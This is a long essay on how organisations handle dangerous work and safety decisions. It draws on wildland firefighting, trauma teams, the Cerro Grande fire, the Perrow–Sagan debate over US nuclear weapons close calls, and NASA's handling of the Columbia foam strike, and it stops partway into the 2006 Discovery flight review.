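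Authority migration is closest to deference to expertise as the Berkeley group described it on the carriers. Formal authority stays fixed, but a senior officer temporarily lets a lower-ranking specialist decide because the specialist knows more about the problem. Something similar happened at Cerro Grande, when Paul Gleason, formally only an observer, negotiated for the fresh crew that the burn boss had not been able to get. These shifts do not appear on the organisation chart, so an investigator has to reconstruct them from people's memories.

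Finally, when an approach is not working, the commander can pull people back, regroup and start again, which Bigley and Roberts call system resetting. When one of the forest fires crossed a creek, a commander realised that their strategy would no longer work. He changed it even though other sections had to rearrange their work, the team needed more outside resources, and the local community would have to wait longer for the fire to be out.

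Bigley and Roberts found that firefighters could also break rules. One standard procedure forbids crews to attack a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the flames into the other. A firefighter described an incident in which crews used this as their main tactic. The department accepted such improvisation if it served the organisation's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone. This test is sensible, but the person applying it has to judge the danger at the time, and others will judge it later, knowing the outcome.

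The effect of better organisation on firefighters' safety is less certain. Saveland (2005), in *Integral Leadership and Signal Detection for High Reliability Organizing and Learning*, saw no downward trend over the previous ten years in the number of firefighters who died trapped by wildfires, despite significant advances in safety and leadership training. More firefighters were facing more severe fires in those years, which may have hidden an improvement.

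ICS has also had mixed results outside firefighting. The federal government made it the preferred approach to all kinds of emergencies, but it seemingly failed after Hurricane Katrina, as Moynihan recounts in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. In *Collaboration among emergency first responders at major incidents*, a 2026 focus-group study, participants noted that ambulance and police services often lack the ready-made command structure of a fire brigade. They recommended using the same structure for minor incidents too, so that leaders get used to it.

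### How commanders decide

*Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* examines 110 decisions made by 17 commanders and other senior staff, who had a median of 24 years' experience. Two of the researchers lived with the fire teams for eight days, during fires that burned over 25,000 acres and took about 4,000 people to fight. The researchers discussed 50 of the decisions with the staff during the fires and the rest three or five months later. For each decision, they coded how the person who made it had assessed the situation and how they had chosen what to do.

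In 51 per cent of the cases, the commander recognised the kind of situation and the response it needed, without comparing alternatives side by side. At most he checked his first idea, or considered one option at a time until he found one that would work. He compared several courses of action in 45 per cent of the cases. Nearly a third of the decisions took less than thirty seconds.

The men compared options more often when the problem was about people. They did so in 38 per cent of decisions within their own jobs, such as where to put a control line, and in 61 per cent of decisions that involved other teams, local landowners or managing staff. Taynor and colleagues think this is because the men had more experience of fires than of organisations.

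One commander had about eighty people digging a fire line between steep ridges. Smoke had lain close to the ground for days, but it was starting to lift and the fire was becoming more active. He then heard that the radio link would be down for a while. He asked for a helicopter to look for fire below his crews, and told the crews to go down to a creek if he gave the order. An observer reported a puff of white smoke on their side of the ridge, and then the commander received a second report, of smoke below them. He immediately ordered everyone down, and then heard the roar of the fire.

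The commander relied on what other people saw. One of the men reporting to him was over a mile away, and the commander could not be sure that they were talking about the same piece of ground. Such reliance was typical, and recent information from another person was a driving factor in 88 per cent of the decisions. In earlier research on city fires, commanders had learned about the situation mainly through their own senses, for instance by feeling the heat. In a large wildfire, several people may know the facts while someone else is the best judge of what they mean, so there is no single answer to who knows most.

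Recognition also affects what an expert can tell an accountability forum. If a board asks a commander which alternatives he considered, he may truthfully answer that he considered none. The men in this study could still explain what they had noticed, what they expected to happen and what they were afraid of, and a board could check those answers against the radio log. But the study does not show that they decided well. The researchers coded how the men decided and did not score the results, and either the men or the interviewers had chosen the decisions as important.

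### Lending leadership in a trauma unit

In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied a trauma unit where a team forms around each patient for 15 minutes to an hour. The researchers gave the hospital a pseudonym, but Knowledge at Wharton identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore, which treats more than 7,000 patients a year. Some of the doctors are trainees who arrived only days ago and will leave within a month or two, and the unit has to teach them while keeping patients alive.

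The researchers interviewed 33 staff and spent more than 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients. They first asked who the leader was, and the answers confused them. Most staff named three people: the attending surgeon, who is the senior specialist; the fellow, a surgeon in an extra year of training; and the admitting resident, a more junior doctor assigned to the patient. The three rank strictly in that order. Any of them can lead, but staff expect only one to do so at a time.

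Senior doctors in trauma teams repeatedly hand the lead to a junior doctor and take it back, which Klein and colleagues call dynamic delegation. In one case, an attending surgeon arrived a few minutes after the patient, sat about eight feet from the bed and took notes while the fellow led. When the patient moaned, the surgeon went to the bedside, questioned the fellow and ordered tests. He then returned to his chair, and the fellow resumed the lead.

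Three things affect when the lead moves:

- The patient's condition. Seniors take over when a patient needs immediate treatment to survive or has an unfamiliar problem, and they step back when the case is routine.
- The senior doctor's style. Some like to keep control, and colleagues call them micromanagers. Others are happy to sit down.
- Confidence. Seniors hand over more readily when they trust the junior, and when they trust themselves to put right whatever the junior gets wrong. A fellow described giving residents "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient".

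On the carriers, fast work moved influence down towards experienced petty officers. In the trauma unit, the attending, who is both the most senior doctor and the most expert, takes the lead under pressure. When things are calm, the attending temporarily hands the lead to a less expert junior so that the junior can learn. Both patterns can be consistent with deference to expertise, because rank and expertise often belong to different people on a carrier but go together among these surgeons.

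The unit's nurses are more like the petty officers. They rank below the residents but usually know more, and they will tell a resident to stop doing something wrong or fetch the attending. Residents complain about this every month, but the senior doctors ignore the complaints. One attending explained that he in effect approves the nurses' orders in advance and takes responsibility for what they do. This handles accountability well because the nurse can act immediately on what she knows and a named doctor answers for it, but it only works if the doctor knows the nurses well enough to give that approval.

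Klein and colleagues saw few of the quarrels and mistakes one might expect from such frequent changes. They credit the nurses, the standard protocols for the first minutes of treatment, and everyone knowing that the trainees will soon move on. But they studied one exceptionally good unit and looked for what its teams had in common, so they cannot show that dynamic delegation improved patients' outcomes.

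Two papers provide some separate evidence on when senior doctors should step back. Seokhwa Yun and colleagues spent six months observing trauma admissions, shadowing teams and interviewing specialists for *Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation* (2003). In *Contingent Leadership and Effectiveness of Trauma Resuscitation Teams* (2005), Yun, Faraj and Sims proposed and tested a model based partly on that kind of fieldwork. They compared directive leadership, in which the leader tells people what to do, with empowering leadership, which leaves more decisions to the team.

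Directive leadership was more effective when the patient was severely injured or the team was inexperienced. Empowering leadership was more effective when the injuries were less severe and when the team was experienced, and it gave people more opportunities to learn. These findings fit what the Baltimore surgeons said about urgency and trust. They are less helpful when an experienced team treats a severely injured patient, because the severity favours directive leadership while the experience favours empowering leadership, and somebody still has to judge which matters more.

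### The Cerro Grande fire

An attending surgeon who steps up to the bed takes charge of the whole team as well as the decision. But at Cerro Grande in May 2000, the person in charge of the fire had no authority over the crews needed to control it.

In the two weeks before the burn, four planned fires nearby had escaped, and neighbouring agencies were nervous. On the Thursday evening, the crew lit a one-acre test fire, which went well. But Weick and Sutcliffe remark in *Managing the Unexpected* that a crew of twenty who have come to light a fire are poorly placed to notice reasons to call it off.

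The crew then began to burn a strip about three feet wide around the edge of the area, to keep the main fire from spreading later. They were supposed to put out both edges of the strip, but the inner edge was hard to extinguish, so Mike Powell, the burn boss, let it burn inwards. After that, they could no longer leave the interior unlit. Around midnight he sent an exhausted crew of ten down the mountain for their own safety, along with five others, which left six people to hold the fire.

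The dispatcher refused to send a fresh crew at three in the morning, and when Powell tried again after six, nobody answered the phone. At half past seven, dispatch asked whether he was declaring an escaped fire. Powell said no, he was trying to prevent one. Dispatch replied that, on its reading of the policy, it could not release a crew until he declared that the fire was out of control.

Gleason had come back at six and was alarmed to find the fire moving so fast with no help on the way. He called Roy Weaver, the superintendent of the national monument, who promised a crew and a helicopter after heated negotiations over the bill. The helicopter arrived at 10:30 without a bucket for water. When the crew arrived at eleven, the people on the mountain had been working for close to thirty hours, well past their normal limit of sixteen.

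Each transfer of command left a named person in charge. Powell was burn boss until ten on Friday morning, when Gleason took over so that Powell could sleep. At one in the afternoon the fire escaped and officially became a wildfire, and Gleason became incident commander. He planned to light backfires some distance ahead of the flames to use up their fuel, and this worked well until shortly before noon on Sunday, when unexpected winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove the fire towards Los Alamos. He stayed in command until a full team could relieve him. These transfers fit FEMA's listed reasons quite well, since Gleason was fresher and more expert than Powell, and the escape had changed the fire's official status.

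It was much less clear who was in charge of sending help. The dispatcher who turned Powell down was a temporary replacement and may not have known that most of the crew had left. A formal briefing between Powell and Gleason could not have fixed these problems, because the gaps in information and authority were in dispatch.

The formal investigations repeatedly examined whether Powell had conveyed enough urgency when he asked for help. The board of inquiry described the judgements at Cerro Grande as "not arbitrary, capricious, or unreasonable", given what people knew before the burn. Powell was easy to question because everyone knew he had been in charge. It is harder to say whose job it was to make sure that burn bosses and dispatchers understood the policy on standby crews the same way. Thompson's proposal to appoint overseers for an organisation's structure in advance would have assigned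 that job, although the overseer at Cerro Grande would have needed authority over several agencies.

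## US nuclear weapons and the dispute over whether reliability can be organised

At Cerro Grande, the burn boss understood the fire, but the dispatchers controlled the fresh crews. Better rules might have solved that problem. Charles Perrow thought no rule could solve it in the most dangerous systems, because the people who understand a failure and the people who must control it are bound to be in different places. The best-known test of this idea is a study of US nuclear weapons.

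### Perrow's dilemma

SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by a Norwegian research institute, sets out Perrow's argument in three steps:

1. In an interactively complex system, failures combine in ways that nobody can write a procedure for. The operators nearest the trouble need discretion to act and to talk directly to each other.
2. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too fast for consultation, and separate local fixes may collide. Somebody at the centre has to coordinate the response, or drill everyone in it beforehand.
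3. An organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at the same time. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, nobody can control it effectively, however they organise.

The dilemma is partly about information. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that only the top levels have a complete view of the system, while only lower-level operators can make sense of small failures that interact unexpectedly. At Three Mile Island, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made things worse. About two hours into the accident, a new arrival saw what the others had missed. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted otherwise.

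Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign such systems, which would make them considerably less efficient. He wanted society to give up technologies that could not be redesigned and whose failure could be catastrophic, including large nuclear power stations and strategic nuclear weapons.

The third step is the weakest. Taken literally, it is close to a tautology, as SINTEF notes, but an organisation can centralise some things and leave others to the people on the spot.

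### Weick's reply

Karl Weick replied in 1987, in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, that an organisation can centralise the premises on which decisions rest and leave the decisions to individuals. These premises include what counts as a danger, what matters most and what colleagues will probably do. People learn them through training, stories and years of shared work, and their separate choices should still fit together because they start from the same assumptions.

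Perrow himself had already said something similar in a 1977 article, which *You centralize so that you can decentralize* (2025) quotes: "You decentralize, we might say, by centralizing." So the two men agreed that the method exists. That leaves open whether it still works when the trainers never imagined the surprise. The operators at Three Mile Island also had shared premises, but those premises were wrong.

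To instil premises this deeply, an organisation may also need to impose harsh discipline and allow people little autonomy, which fits badly with democratic values. Armed forces already do both, so if Weick's method works anywhere, it should work there.

### How Sagan set up the test

Both camps agree that serious accidents are rare, so a good safety record is not evidence for one over the other. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan therefore asked what each camp should expect to find inside the organisation, and searched formerly classified archives for close calls. He based the high-reliability researchers' predictions on the conditions they credited for good safety records, which Daniel Little lists in *High reliability organizations*. He compared these predictions with Perrow's.

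| | High-reliability researchers expect | Perrow expects |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other aims |
| Backups | Spare people and devices catch failures | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| Decisions | People near the danger decide, and a shared culture keeps them consistent | Complexity needs local control and coupling needs central control |
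| Training | Constant drills prepare people for trouble | Nobody can drill for what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | People learn from accidents and near misses | Blame and self-interest distort the lessons |

US nuclear weapons command should have been a strong case for the view that reliability can be organised. It had strict discipline, plenty of money and leaders with strong reasons to fear an accident, and no American weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion. If its close calls nevertheless had the causes Perrow described, organisations with fewer advantages would be unlikely to do better.

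### A bear at the fence

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region.

Somebody had wired the alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin wrongly, so the pilots heard the klaxon ordering them to take off instead of a sabotage warning. Their fighters carried nuclear weapons for use against Soviet bombers. The pilots knew there were no practice drills at that level of alert, so they believed war had begun.

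The intruder at Duluth was a bear. The base contacted Duluth and learned that there was no attack, but by then the aircraft were already moving. A man drove a car towards them, signalling them to stop.

The bear, the wiring fault and the ban on drills were each harmless enough alone, but nobody had planned for all three together. The ban was a sensible precaution against confusion, but it also removed the pilots' best reason to doubt the klaxon. The case is awkward for Weick because the pilots acted correctly on premises they all shared.

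But the rescue is awkward for Perrow's argument, because somebody checked, somebody improvised, and the fighters stopped in time, much as the carrier researchers would have hoped. If the fighters had taken off, nervous crews with nuclear weapons would have been hunting for enemy bombers while American bombers were also in the air. That was dangerous, though it would not necessarily have led to a nuclear explosion.

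### The bomber over Thule

The United States had a large radar station at Thule, in north-west Greenland, to give early warning of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, its headquarters could not tell whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had failed. From 1961 the Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that its crew could report whether the station was still standing.

This precaution soon proved useful. In November 1961 the bomber force's headquarters lost contact with Thule and with the national air defence command at the same time. The lines were supposed to be independent, so an attack seemed the likely explanation, and bomber crews across the country prepared to take off. The aircraft near Thule then confirmed that the base was intact. The lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

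On 21 January 1968 the bomber on this duty was carrying four hydrogen bombs. A crew member had put foam cushions under a seat, near a heating vent, and they caught fire when he drew extra hot air from the engines to warm the cabin. Smoke filled the aircraft and the electrical power failed. Six of the seven men survived. The bomber crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. There was no nuclear explosion, because the designers had built the bombs to withstand such an accident.

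Sagan was interested in what would have happened if the aircraft had crashed on the radar station. Headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, just as in a Soviet attack. If a bomb had also produced a nuclear explosion, sensors at the site would have reported that too. The Air Force had added the bomber to rule out false warnings, but the crash would have caused a very convincing one. In his abstract for a talk, *Limits of safety*, Sagan calls this kind of problem a hidden common-mode failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that people had assumed were separate.

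The bomber did prevent confusion in 1961, whereas the disaster that the 1968 crash could have caused is hypothetical, and even a convincing false warning might not have started a war. But the crash does show that the planners had miscounted their safeguards. They had treated the bomber as independent of the radar, although it regularly flew near the radar carrying explosives.

The evidence on learning is worse for the optimists. Two years before the Thule crash, another bomber with four hydrogen bombs had broken up over Palomares in Spain. The Air Force cut back its armed flights but resisted ending them until after Thule. Perrow considers the role of group interests one of Sagan's main additions to the theory. On this account, safety lost out to the organisations' own interests, production pressures and "macho" values.

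No one was accountable to the people of Greenland either. Denmark, which governed the island, banned nuclear weapons from its territory, but in 1957 a Danish prime minister let the Americans understand that he would not object to weapons at Thule. This remained secret until 1995, so the Danish parliament could hardly question it.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when someone with legitimate authority orders its use, and it must never go off by accident or when someone without authority tries to use it. These requirements conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer may also jam in a war, and a spare set of codes is another set that somebody can steal.

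The same conflict affects who decides. If only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. President Eisenhower therefore delegated some of this authority in advance. He began with air defence in 1956, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had written instructions allowing them to retaliate for a nuclear attack if there was no time to get the president's decision. In early 1961 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a major Soviet action and could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

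This reasoning has a misleading resemblance to the case for deference to expertise on the carriers, where the person on the spot can also see what is happening and has no time to ask. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that when a deckhand halts a landing, the result is a safe state, so he needs no wider knowledge. A commander who uses nuclear authority takes a step that nobody can undo. He needs the wider picture, but he receives the authority precisely when he is cut off from it.

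A commander with advance authority to use nuclear weapons may also be wrong about being cut off from his superiors. In November 1961, an overheated motor caused a communications failure that looked like the start of a war. Advance delegation therefore leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to whoever can still make it, who may not be the person who knows most about the situation.

Several safeguards were meant to preserve accountability despite this delegation. The president remained responsible for choosing the commanders and writing the conditions, and a commander who used the authority would have to show that the conditions had been met. At lower levels, rules requiring at least two people to handle or launch a weapon made it hard for one officer to act alone. In 1962, Kennedy also began having coded locks fitted to weapons in Europe.

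Apart from the locks and the two-person rules, these arrangements work like a ship captain's responsibility. A naval court can still judge a captain after a collision, but after a nuclear war there might be no president, court or congress to hear the commander's explanation. Accountability for harm on that scale has to come mostly beforehand, when others can still question the rules. That was not possible here because the instructions stayed secret for about four decades.

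### The exchange of 1994

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* invited the two sides to respond to Sagan's book. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts what followed.

In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", Todd La Porte denied that the theories competed and presented the Berkeley work as a continuation of Perrow's. Gene Rochlin, who joined La Porte in a rejoinder to Perrow, had already called the label "high reliability" unfortunate in 1993, because it suggested that an organisation had met an absolute standard. He preferred "reliability-seeking". This is La Porte and Rochlin's best point, because a list of near misses does not refute their claim if the claim is only that certain people manage a demanding technology unusually well.

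Perrow did not accept the truce. He doubted that the fieldworkers had stayed objective after spending so long alongside the people they were studying. He had grounds for this, since the Berkeley group needed the Navy's trust to get aboard and based its error estimate for the arresting gear on the memories of Navy specialists. But Perrow and Sagan worked largely from documents, which, as Bourrier notes, were mostly written after something had gone wrong. Such documents cover few of the days when people quietly put things right.

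La Porte and Rochlin made modest claims, which is awkward for managers who treat their findings as advice. Rochlin wrote in 1996, "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there."

### Reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues, writing as engineers, argue that both camps confused reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it is likely to do what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions, whereas a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning people nearby, and a plant that is never built is safe but makes nothing.

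Accidents can happen even when no part fails. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a spurious signal, as engineers knew they would. The software followed its specification, treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. More reliable legs or a second copy of the software would not have prevented the crash.

For nuclear weapons, the distinction between reliability and safety is very close to that between "always" and "never". Delegating authority in advance to use the weapons increases reliability but reduces safety. The bomber force's readiness is therefore not necessarily evidence that the organisation was safe.

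The distinction also explains much of the dispute over backups. Spare parts and extra people protect well against random failures in loosely coupled systems, such as a wrong setting on a carrier's arresting gear, but poorly against design mistakes. Leveson and colleagues argue that the Berkeley cases were mostly loosely coupled. The wide spacing and separate sectors of air traffic control leave room to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. If they are right, the Berkeley group never showed that good organisation can prevent accidents in the systems Perrow was worried about. Perrow accepts that separation rules loosened the coupling in air traffic control. This also undercuts his pessimism, because it means that engineers can sometimes remove the danger through design.

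They are also sceptical of front-line discretion. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport avoids one hazard but may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot lacks the information to prevent this, so somebody has to change the runways or procedures. Operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and sometimes caused them, and usually nobody can tell which until afterwards.

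### Can evidence settle it?

Roberts concedes that researchers study organisations they already believe to be reliable, a problem known as selecting on the dependent variable. Bourrier confirms that the Berkeley group chose its cases this way deliberately and never meant to test a large sample.

Perrow's side has the opposite problem, because its theory is built mainly from accidents and near misses. The theory is open to Perrow's own criticism of investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them without looking at plants that had both conditions but no accident.

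It is also unclear which systems the theory covers. Perrow admitted in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Coupling may also change over time. Roberto (2007), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, describes Scott Snook's study of the US fighters that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook concluded that the organisation policing the no-fly zone was loosely coupled most of the time but occasionally became tightly coupled, and that the danger lay in the shift. Nuclear forces probably went through a similar shift in October 1962. According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow rejected the idea that time matters in this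 way and maintained that such accidents are inevitable whatever practices people follow, but that claim is compatible with any safety record because it gives no rate or date.

Accidental nuclear explosions are also too rare for a count of them to give a precise estimate of the risk. The United States has had none in its 81 years with nuclear weapons. If the risk had been 1 in 27 every year, the chance of having none in 81 years would have been (26/27)^81, or about 5 per cent. The record therefore makes an annual risk much higher than 1 in 27 unlikely, but it is consistent with both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

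Near misses are more common, but Leveson and colleagues observe that people can read Sagan's collection as proof of either luck or robust defences. Asking what stopped each near miss helps to separate the two. At Thule, the engineers' bomb design prevented a nuclear explosion, but only luck kept the aircraft away from the radar station. Volk Field was a mix of the two, because checking with Duluth was good practice but the aircraft were caught on the ground with only minutes to spare.

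The general dispute probably cannot be settled as the two sides have argued it. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments have hardly changed over the years and that critics still complain of poorly defined concepts. A fair test would require researchers to choose organisations before anyone knew their safety records, measure complexity and coupling from their designs, and then follow them for a long time. Hospitals are better suited to this than nuclear forces because there are many of them and they record deaths.

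Narrower questions are much easier to answer. For example, an engineer can find out in advance whether two safeguards are really independent. Anyone who had traced the telephone lines from Thule would have found the relay station in Colorado, whichever theory they believed.

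## The loss of the space shuttle Columbia

Tracing the telephone lines from Thule could have revealed the hidden fault in advance. In January 2003, NASA engineers wanted a similarly simple check, a photograph of the space shuttle Columbia's left wing, but their managers turned them down.

Columbia took off on 16 January with seven people aboard. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the wing. NASA (2011) describes the piece as 21 to 27 inches long and moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. The foam broke through the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels that protect the wing's front edge from heat. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air came through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium frame. The shuttle broke up and the whole crew died. The independent Columbia Accident Investigation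 Board gave this as the physical cause in its *Report Volume I* (2003), after nearly seven months' work.

### Sixteen days in January

The day-by-day record comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the same report.

On Friday 17 January, the group that reviews launch films saw the strike. It was larger than any they had seen, and no camera showed clearly where the foam had hit. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager in Florida, to seek military images of the wing in orbit. By that afternoon, before anyone had analysed the strike, senior managers had decided that it was not dangerous and that dealing with it could wait until after the holiday weekend.

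Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They became part of a Debris Assessment Team led by Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations. Under NASA's procedures, it should have been a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and managers directing it. The team had the right experts and a deadline, but because nobody gave it that status, no manager felt responsible for its work.

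One engineer used Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles under the shuttle. Crater had been tested on pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it for this strike, but he did not consult the more experienced group in California that had previously done this work. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, suggested that debris would penetrate the RCC panels at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, foam hit the panels at 21 degrees, but the team discounted this result too because foam is less dense than ice.

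The engineers knew how uncertain all this was, and they wanted pictures. On Tuesday 21 January a United Space Alliance manager, Bob White, telephoned Lambert Austin, a NASA manager in Houston, to ask what it would take to get them. Rocha e-mailed his superiors in the engineering directorate to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Such requests usually went to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, but its managers had shown little interest in the engineers' work. Its chair, Linda Ham, had said that morning that there was not much anyone could do about the debris.

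All three requests for images failed on Wednesday. Hale telephoned the Defense Department, five days after Page had asked him to, and Austin had also made enquiries there. When Austin told Ham about this, Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, and she never asked the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes. Rocha then learned by e-mail that the office in charge of the orbiter was not asking for outside help. His team took this as a refusal of its own request, although managers had mostly been reacting to the other two.

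Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", showed a printed copy to a colleague and never sent it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to seek images through another channel. Rocha declined because the same managers would have had to agree.

On Friday 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the team's results that they lined the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later, a manager summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked whether the debris strike was only a "turnaround issue", meaning a repair between flights, he agreed. The official minutes left out the strike.

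By the following Monday, Rocha and other engineers in Houston had also agreed that their analysis showed no danger to the flight, though most of them still wanted the pictures. So nobody at NASA knew there was a hole in the wing. The engineers knew how little their analysis could prove, but the people making the decision never learned this.

### Proving that the shuttle was unsafe

NASA is supposed to require proof that an operation is safe before going ahead. The Board found that managers instead required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, so doubt counted in favour of carrying on.

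A manager had told Madera that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board asked team members what this meant, most of them shrugged. They needed images to prove the damage but couldn't get them without proving it first. A NASA leader later described the same problem in remarks published by SpaceRef, saying that the military would have helped if NASA had called the matter urgent, but that NASA "had no basis upon which to determine urgency".

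The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger found that NASA had placed the same burden on one of its contractors before that launch.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can prove whether an operation is safe. This applies to a space flight and to an AI workload that somebody wants to stop. The burden should then depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose an engineer had estimated a 1 in 100 chance of fatal damage and a 1 in 2 chance of a successful rescue. On those estimates, taking images of the shuttle would have interrupted some experiments but offered a 1 in 200 chance of saving seven people.

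Ham's best argument was that even if NASA saw damage, it could do nothing about it. Managers believed this without studying it. After the accident, the Board asked NASA to study what it could have done. By working around the clock, NASA could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have lasted until the 15th, when they would have run out of the canisters that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Board called a rescue challenging but feasible, although it would have exposed four more astronauts to the same danger from foam.

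The plan also required managers to be certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, but Hale did not telephone the military until that day. The five days in which little was done about Page's request may have mattered as much as the refusal.

### A familiar maintenance problem

NASA classed a problem as "in-family" if it fell within previous experience and "out-of-family" if it did not. United Space Alliance at first called the strike out-of-family. Managers then noticed that the foam was about as large as a piece that had come off the same part of the tank two missions earlier, and began to treat the event as familiar. But the earlier piece had hit a booster rocket, and this one had hit the wing.

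This classification largely settled the question, because a turnaround issue is by definition fixed after landing, which left managers nothing to decide during the flight. It also gave the safety staff little basis for objecting. When a manager from NASA's headquarters safety office asked about images, a colleague in Houston replied that he had heard the event was in-family. The agency's highest-ranking safety official, Bryan O'Connor, said he would defer to shuttle management.

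Reopening the question would have risked delaying the next flight, because NASA had to resolve serious problems before flying again. That flight was about a month away, and Ham was due to help manage it. She looked up the earlier justification for flying with foam loss and called it "lousy" in an e-mail. The justification relied largely on foam having done no dangerous damage in 112 flights.

Managers did defer to someone they considered an expert. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer with close connections to them, assured them early on that the foam strike was a maintenance matter and that they did not need images. He knew a great deal about tiles, but he was not an expert on RCC, and nobody asked where his expertise ended. A rule requiring managers to defer to experts might therefore have changed nothing, because they could reasonably have thought they were following it.

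### What the Board took from the theorists and the Navy

The Board consulted Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts on high-reliability theory and drew on Perrow and Sagan for normal accident theory. It decided that neither theory entirely fitted the accident, but it drew on both. The Board used high-reliability theory to describe the culture NASA ought to have, including training people to know when to centralise a problem and when to hand it over. It took from normal accident theory the warning that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause failures, but it feared that believing accidents to be inevitable would lead NASA to accept risks it could prevent.

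Columbia does not fit Perrow's theory well. Foam damaging a wing was an unwanted interaction between two parts, but engineers saw it happen and had a lot of slack, with over two weeks to respond. The Board did find a version of Perrow's dilemma at NASA, which had a centralised management team and a decentralised group of experts but could not run both at once. The Board considered the weak connection between them the most compelling reason for the poor communication.

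The Board looked to two US Navy programmes for a better model. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had by then accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which certifies that submarines can resist and recover from flooding, began after the Navy lost USS Thresher in 1963. In both programmes, a separate technical organisation owns the technical requirements, so managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive them on their own. Naval Reactors also expects disagreement, and if nobody offers a minority opinion, its managers have to examine the case critically themselves.

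At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. One safety official in Houston held four overlapping roles and had to review his own activities. The programme had also granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The Board chose the Navy programmes for comparison because of their good records, which is the usual weakness of research on high-reliability organisations. Reactors are also better understood than the shuttle, which had spent only about three years in orbit in total. But the programmes show that an organisation can give experts a permanent office with formal power, so that they do not depend on a manager's willingness to listen. Defense.info's *Weak Signals, Hard Decisions* (2026) in turn uses Columbia to teach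 the Navy and Marine Corps about risk.

The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also verify independently that a shuttle was ready for launch. Finally, it would decide what counted as an anomaly, so the people who had to keep to the schedule would no longer choose whether a problem was "in-family" or "out-of-family".

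NASA adopted part of this. It created independent engineering capacity and made the Mission Management Team practise in a more structured way, according to BTW Media. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. On that flight, in July 2005, the external tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

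### The administrator overrules his experts

In June 2006 NASA held a two-day review to decide whether the shuttle Discovery should fly the next mission, STS-121. The remaining worry was the ice/frost ramps, the foam over brackets on the tank. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that engineers had tried a new design, but it did worse than the old one in wind-tunnel tests. NASA rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", which meant that this foam would probably destroy a shuttle over the life of the programme. STS-121 would be the first flight with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk" (Spaceflight Now).

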